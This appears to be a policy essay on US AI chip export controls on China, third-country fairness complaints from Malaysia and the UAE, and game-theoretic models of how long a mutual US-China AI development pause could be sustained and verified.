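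China proposes equal access as an alternative. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Equal access appeals to governments that have few chips, but it does not address the American worry, because it would also include the Chinese army.

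The United States replies that Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion makes Chinese companies different from other buyers. Matthew Axelrod, who then led export enforcement at the Commerce Department, said in 2024 that the controls were meant to impede China's military modernization, its weapons of mass destruction and its ability to repress human rights.

The case for restricting a whole country depends on how well officials can tell buyers apart. Suppose that 100 Chinese companies want chips and that 10 of them would share the chips with the army. A complete ban stops those 10 but also punishes the other 90, which have done nothing wrong. If inspectors could identify eight of the 10 and wrongly suspected only five of the others, checking each buyer would spare 85 innocent companies but let two dangerous ones through. If inspectors could do no better than guess, the ban would be much easier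 to defend.

The US government seems to think that sellers can do some checking of their Chinese customers. Its January 2026 rule requires sellers of H200s to vet those customers and take precautions against misuse through remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS then approved large sales to Tencent and Alibaba despite their alleged military links. The military argument is still a good reason to withhold the much more powerful Blackwells, but it is a weaker reason to deny an ordinary Chinese company the same H200s that Tencent was allowed to buy.

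### Complaints from countries that are not the target

The fairness complaint is stronger from other countries, because they lose access to chips over a rivalry that is not theirs. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* draws on three arguments from political philosophy: that trade should offer fair gains to everyone involved, that people who coerce others owe them a justification, and that interdependent economies should share essential resources fairly. The article accepts that security is a legitimate concern, but argues that governments should limit controls to truly strategic technology and check that the controls work.

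The AI Diffusion Rule showed how arbitrary it can look to sort countries into tiers. Austria and Germany share a single market, but the rule put Germany in the top tier and Austria in the middle one. Hmaidi and Chang pointed out in *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress* that a cloud company with Austrian customers would have had a reason to build its data center in Germany. The middle-tier caps were high enough to make little difference at first, but many European governments resented the way Washington had imposed them.

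In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the law student Shivam Kumar argues that a country in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier had no international forum in which to contest its place and no right to an explanation. He compares the tiers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which an Indian official called "nuclear apartheid". The comparison is harsh, since the Diffusion Rule let countries earn better terms by tightening their own controls, while the treaty has no procedure for becoming a recognized nuclear power.

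The November 2026 rule replaced tiers with a label for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, which BIS said presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Rediff's *Ahead of Trump visit, China slams US curbs on chips*). The label applies to honest Brazilian companies as well as smugglers. Because the rule exempts American-owned companies, two data centers on the same street in Johor could face different rules, even if the Malaysian one checks its customers more carefully. Washington can punish American owners more easily, which is a real security reason for the difference, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage.

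Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the data center boom, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each fell by nearly 20 percent the day after the announcement, according to International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. In its worst case, the Malaysian bank CIMB expected the rule to cut the country's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. That is a small loss for the whole economy, but data centers and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

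### Whether resentment changes what governments do

Malaysia should be a good place to test whether discrimination makes countries unwilling to help, and its officials have mostly cooperated. When the AI Diffusion Rule put Malaysia in the middle tier, a deputy trade minister said only that there were "ways to deal with it" (The Sun's *Liew*). In 2025, after pressure from Washington, Malaysia introduced its own controls on moving American AI chips out of the country.

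Malaysia's response to the Megaspeed scandal followed the same pattern. On November 12, 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and that he could not see what law would apply if it had bought the chips for its own use (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Washington announced the new license requirement four days later. By November 18, Malaysia was investigating the company and Johari was telling data centers to comply with the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. The following week, the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

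Malaysia seems to follow the American rules because it depends on American chips, not because it agrees with the rules. Johari said that anyone who wanted American chips had to follow American rules. He also said that he had seen no documents proving that data center tenants had re-exported chips, that "we cannot simply accuse", and that the United States should check buyers itself and tell Malaysia who they were (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). These statements may be reasonable demands for evidence or signs of reluctant enforcement.

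Malaysia's planned disclosure law for data centers will be a better test, because the government would also collect information about their customers. But the bill will not reach parliament until 2027, and in late November the trade ministry still had no details of data centers' Chinese customers, as The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports. Some operators may not know much either, because they rent only the building and power to companies that bring their own chips.

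The disclosure requirement will cover only chips subject to American export controls, so a data center that bought Huawei chips might have less to report. This makes sense if Malaysia only wants to satisfy Washington, but it also gives companies with Chinese customers a small reason to choose a Chinese supplier.

There is little sign so far that countries are switching to Chinese chips out of resentment. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Huawei also has few chips to spare. Hmaidi and Chang concluded in 2025 that other countries would have to accept American rules until someone else could supply high-end AI chips, and Malaysia's actions since then fit that prediction.

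The Western allies objected in the 1950s to stricter rules for China than for the Soviet bloc, and they could act on that objection by selling China their own goods. Malaysia has no advanced chips of its own to sell. Its resentment would matter more if Huawei began exporting chips in large numbers, because Malaysia could then buy from Huawei instead. Beijing could also punish cooperation with Washington. When it condemned the guidance on Huawei chips in 2025, it warned that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law.

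### What the United Arab Emirates got

The United Arab Emirates shows that a country can get out of a suspect category. The Emirati company G42 gave up its Chinese partners to get Nvidia chips, and in July 2026 Washington eased licensing for the whole country.

G42's concession is some evidence that better terms can change conduct. It was bigger than anything Malaysia has offered, and it came after a negotiation in which both sides gained something. But the investment in American AI infrastructure that Washington reportedly required of the Emirates has nothing to do with whether chips will reach China. A poorer country with equally good customs officers could not offer that investment, so it might reasonably conclude that Washington was selling exemptions.

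Separate deals can therefore increase participation but also strengthen the charge of discrimination. Other countries are more likely to accept the unequal treatment if they can see what the favored country did to earn better terms.

### Replacing a country's name with a test of conduct

The obvious remedy is to judge chip buyers by their conduct rather than their country. The United States has tried versions of this. Under a 2024 program, a foreign data center could be approved in advance and then import chips without separate licenses, if its government also promised to keep the technology safe (Export Compliance Daily (2024)). The AI Diffusion Rule included a similar program for approved companies. Neither program was open to Chinese companies, whatever their conduct.

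A rule can single out a country without naming it. In 2014, the WTO's Appellate Body found that a European Union ban on seal products broke the equal-treatment rule. The ban named no country, but it exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other Indigenous communities. Almost all seal products from Greenland qualified for the exemption, while most of those from Canada and Norway did not. Under trade law, then, a rule's effects matter as well as its wording, and the same approach helps in judging fairness.

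The table applies it to four possible conditions for buying advanced chips. The first resembles the present American rule, and the last is the condition in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement.

| Condition for getting chips | Could a Chinese company meet it? | Who else might fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Its headquarters and parent are outside the listed countries | Only under new owners | Companies from Russia, Iran and other listed countries |
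| It keeps military customers out and lets inspectors check | Yes, if Beijing allowed inspections | Any company that refused |
| Its government cannot make it help the military | Only if China changed its laws | Companies in many countries, probably including the United States |
| Its government regulates large training runs to an agreed standard | Yes, if Beijing adopted the standard | Any country without such rules, possibly including the United States |

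The condition about government power would be the easiest to abuse, though it sounds neutral, because many governments can order companies to help with national defense. If Washington refused chips to China on this ground and sold them to the United Arab Emirates without applying the same test, the rule would discriminate as much as one that named China.

The inspection condition is better, even if every Chinese company failed it at first. It concerns the danger Washington says it is worried about, and Beijing could change the result by letting inspectors in. A Chinese company that still failed would be in the same position as a Malaysian company that refused to show its records. A neutral rule that only one country fails is therefore less discriminatory if that country can realistically pass and others that behave the same way also fail.

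Someone trustworthy must also do the judging. Kumar concedes that published criteria would still sort countries, and that countries with more advanced technology would have more influence over the criteria. He thinks shared control would still be an improvement, citing the move from CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which admitted more countries and published its lists. Wassenaar also shows the drawback of shared control, because Russia has used its effective veto there since 2022 to block new controls on advanced chips.

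Published criteria would also help the United States legally. In an earlier case about China's raw material exports, a WTO panel objected that licensing officials had undefined discretion to refuse licenses. The November rule has a similar problem because BIS has not published its criteria for approving data centers.

A test that China can pass might let China have the chips. Washington could accept that if it only wanted to keep them from the Chinese army and could verify how companies used them, but not if it wanted the largest possible lead over China, because a civilian lab that obeyed every rule could still narrow the gap. Washington would then be objecting to China's progress itself, and no test of a company's conduct could remove the discrimination.

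## Whether one-sided restrictions or mutual limits are more stable

A chip restriction could keep China well behind in AI and still make the world more dangerous, if it gave China a reason to attack. An arrangement is stable when neither side can gain by breaking out of it, retaliating or striking first. One-sided denial is stable only if China tolerates being behind, while mutual limits require each side to expect that it would catch the other cheating in time to respond.

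Neither the US nor the Chinese government showed much interest in mutual limits when Amodei proposed slowing AI development in September 2026. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony".

### How denial could provoke China

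China has already retaliated once against American restrictions, by limiting rare earth exports in 2025. The restrictions also "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. Chinese-made chips would make a later agreement harder to enforce, because foreign suppliers would have no sales records for them and could not cut off the supply if China cheated.

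A modest American lead may also be safer than an overwhelming one, which could give China a reason to strike first. As an invented example, suppose control over the most advanced AI is worth 100, and China expects to end up with only 10 if it does nothing. It would lose 10 by attempting sabotage, which would have an even chance of raising its share to 40. On average China would end up with 25, or 15 after subtracting the loss, so it would do better to attack. If it expected to get 30 without attacking, sabotage would leave it with an average of 25 after the loss, so it would do better to wait.

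Amodei wants a lead "as large as possible", and Anthropic writes that there is limited time to "lock in that lead". Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States got such an advantage. Bauschard also doubts that slightly better models would lead to military domination. If Bauschard is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also gains less from denying China the technology.

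Chip controls might also make a war over Taiwan more tempting to China. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips, which China cannot buy, so a war that destroyed TSMC's factories would set back American AI more than Chinese AI. If China could buy the chips, it would lose that supply too. This argument is easy to overstate, because Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip controls and a war would threaten the rest of China's trade.

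### How a longer lead could help

Supporters of denial argue that a country with a comfortable lead can be more careful. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He would keep restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment during that slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Scher and Thiergart note that with strong export controls and well-protected model weights, the US government might not need an international agreement at first, because it could regulate American labs without worrying that others would overtake them.

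ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. Chinese labs distill American models and save computing power by copying methods that American labs have already proved. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too. If American labs tested each model for six more months before release, Chinese labs would have to wait six more months to learn from it. ChinaTalk expects limits on American labs' computing power to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

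### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a different kind of stability, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals could disable the project, for example with cyberattacks. Knowing this, no country would try. The paper compares this to nuclear deterrence and presents it as a situation that may soon exist, not as a call for attacks.

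The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on what each side could lose. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so it would lose more in an exchange of attacks on data centers. To deter China from sabotage, Washington might have to threaten something other than data centers, which could start a wider conflict. Mistakes are also likely because, from outside, a training run for a medical model can look much like one for a weapon.

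Denial makes both problems worse because it leaves China with fewer data centers to lose and less knowledge of what American labs are doing. Under mutual limits, inspectors could ease some of the suspicions that might otherwise lead to an attack. Sabotage could then be a last resort against a cheater, much as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let members disrupt a dangerous project.

### How long a leader can stop

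In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how long a leading country could pause and what would keep a mutual pause in force. Gan assumes a leader whose AI can already automate machine-learning engineering and a follower six months behind. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Suppose it is 100 points behind. Each month it gains 3.4 points from its own research and closes 13.2 percent of the remaining gap by learning. At first it gains 16.6 points a month, which would close the gap in six months. But if the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn. By the time the gap is 50 points, learning adds only 6.6 points a month. If the two rates stay constant, the time to catch up is:

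catch-up time = ln(1 + share learned × gap ÷ own research) ÷ share learned

With these numbers, the catch-up time is 12 months. In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as computing power grows and AI improves, so the rates are somewhat different. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the follower's rates to match them, so neither number is a finding. The model can explain how a six-month lead might give a country a year to pause, but it does not show that the United States has a year.

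In Gan's scenario, two countries racing at full speed face an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and to 27 percent if both countries pause for 12 months. The leader needs an agreement mainly to pause for longer than a year without being overtaken. A two-year mutual pause lowers the chance to 7 percent.

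These figures hold only if the country that finishes first also ends the danger from the other's AI. Otherwise, the chance of catastrophe is 79 percent with the two-year mutual pause and 99 percent with a race.

### What keeps a mutual pause in force

Gan treats the pause as a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one country before it pays for monitoring.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
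|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In a model with two countries, survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control over AI is worth another 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half the control, so surviving is worth 3. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause and 40 percent if both race. Pausing reduces a country's payoff by 0.2, and racing reduces it by 0.8. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

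A country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0, the payoff from racing, if its rival finds out in time and restarts development. At a 32 percent chance of detection, cheating yields about 2.5 on average, the same as complying, so any higher chance deters it. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so the pause can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than that.

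In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries keep their AI frozen, so monitoring gets more expensive. A follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up sooner, which leaves the leader less time to notice.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after monitoring costs | Worth more than a race? |
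|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, the pause works only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months, and it stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause stays worthwhile until month 31.8, when too little of a planned three-year pause would remain for a cheater to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause never starts. Even a one-month delay in restarting development shortens the baseline limit from 18.9 months to 14.8.

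Gan's standard of deterrence is quite weak. With a 32 percent chance of detection, 68 percent of attempts to cheat would succeed. Gan assumes that governments care only about the average result, but a cautious government might want the success rate below 10 percent. By Gan's formula, that would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country would pay.

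### Which results depend on the assumptions

Warning time shrinks under two fairly simple conditions: computing power keeps growing during the pause, and the AI that a cheater has to match does not improve. But the result that the pause holds until month 18.9 depends on numbers Gan chose for illustration. The values for survival and control were not based on evidence, and if computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the pause would hold only until month 10.9.

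The result changes even more when the payoffs match the scenario's estimates of catastrophe. If a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 40 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race, even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have lowered that risk, and the pause then holds only until month 10.4. Something other than deterrence would have to sustain the pause for the first six months.

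Gan also assumes that a country loses its position once its rival overtakes it, even briefly. In the scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

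The monitoring costs also leave out the security risk of inspection. Coe and Vaynman argue that the openness needed to check an arms agreement can endanger the inspected country. An inspector who confirms that a data center complies with the rules also learns where it is and perhaps how to sabotage it.

### Whether denial makes a later pause easier

Gan finds that a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even if it started six months behind and learned nothing from the leader. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is too much for a pause to start at the baseline cost. The table applies the same formula to followers with less computing power.

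| Follower's computing power compared with the leader's | Months to catch up at the start | How long the pause holds |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 11.3 | 11 months |
| One-fifth | 8.7 | 5 months |
| Half | 6.0 | It never starts |
| Equal | 4.4 | It never starts |

Epoch's estimates, adjusted for rented chips, probably put China between the first two rows. In the model, denying China computing power therefore complements a later pause by making it easier to sustain. Concentrating chips in fewer countries also helps with inspections, as Scher and Thiergart point out, because fewer governments have to agree to them.

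Tightening the controls further would do less than these large differences suggest. In Gan's main scenario, cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time by 1.5 months, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. The two cuts differ in size, but the results suggest that preventing distillation and theft could matter at least as much as withholding more chips.

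Denial can also weaken a pause by making the follower expect to lose a race. The follower then gains less from cooperating, so it is more tempted to cheat. In Gan's main example, each country expects half the control if they race. If the leader expects 55 percent, the pause holds only until month 10.8, and at 60 percent only until month 2.9.

If the follower expects a third or less of the control, Gan's condition for a believable threat cannot be met. The follower would do better to keep pausing than to answer the leader's cheating with a race it would probably lose. The leader could then cheat without fear of starting a race, and no amount of monitoring would reassure the follower. Gan does not connect a country's computing power to its expected share of control, so the model cannot be used to work out how much denial is best. It does suggest that the largest possible lead is a poor starting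 point for a mutual pause.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a mutual pause is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project presents in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. The group expects superintelligence in 2030 if governments do not act, and the plan would delay it to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes how the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both countries could audit. Chip factories would ship only to licensed customers. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

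Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training models in these data centers, up to a capability limit that rose at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use that AI to work on safety. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centers, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it produced.

The pause would last five years, much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. But Gan assumes that a cheating country can use its whole research program, whereas under Plan A it could use only the chips it had hidden. The AI Futures Project thinks that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat.

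The 98.5 percent figure looks optimistic for China. The plan would trace chips outside the largest data centers through the sellers' customer records, but Epoch estimates that about a third of China's computing power came from smuggled chips, often with false paperwork. Large data centers are hard to hide, so auditors would probably still find many of these chips. If they missed 10 percent rather than 1.5 percent, a secret project would have more than six times as much computing power.

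Astral Codex Ten also says that the two countries should not pause indefinitely, because arms agreements tend to break down and better methods would eventually let a small hidden cluster train dangerous AI. One commenter on the plan's announcement would rather restrict the chip supply more heavily than build many new data centers. That would help in Gan's model, because growth in computing power shortens the warning time.

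### Whether China would accept second place

In Townhall's opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to work up to coordinating on nuclear arms. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. The reply illustrates the assurance problem, since China may fear that a stronger partner would use an agreement to keep it weak. However, one remark is weak evidence of official policy, and the Soviet Union had many problems besides arms control.

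In Gan's main example, both countries stop where they are, so China would still be six months behind when the pause ends. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that makes it permanently second. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), they want Washington to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

A government that wants to keep China behind should make its restrictions hard to lift, but one that wants to bargain for mutual limits must be able to lift them once China agrees. China would also need to believe that Washington would keep its side of the deal, and the US ban on Nvidia's H800 chip has made that harder.

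Plan A offers China better terms. Chinese labs could catch up under a common limit, and Astral Codex Ten argues that an enforced tie would suit the country currently behind. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these concessions would probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

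Gan's model also suggests that a pause between equals is harder to sustain. If two countries have the same AI and computing power, and a cheater needs a six-month lead to win, the pause can never start at the baseline cost. If the cheater needs a 12-month lead, the pause lasts until month 12.4. China would find a pause between equals easiest to accept, but such a pause would need the most monitoring.

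Cheaper monitoring would help whichever country was ahead. Gan finds that if monitoring cost half as much, a pause could start even with a follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington track chip sales and also use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Those preparations would not require either government to decide now whether it could accept a tie.
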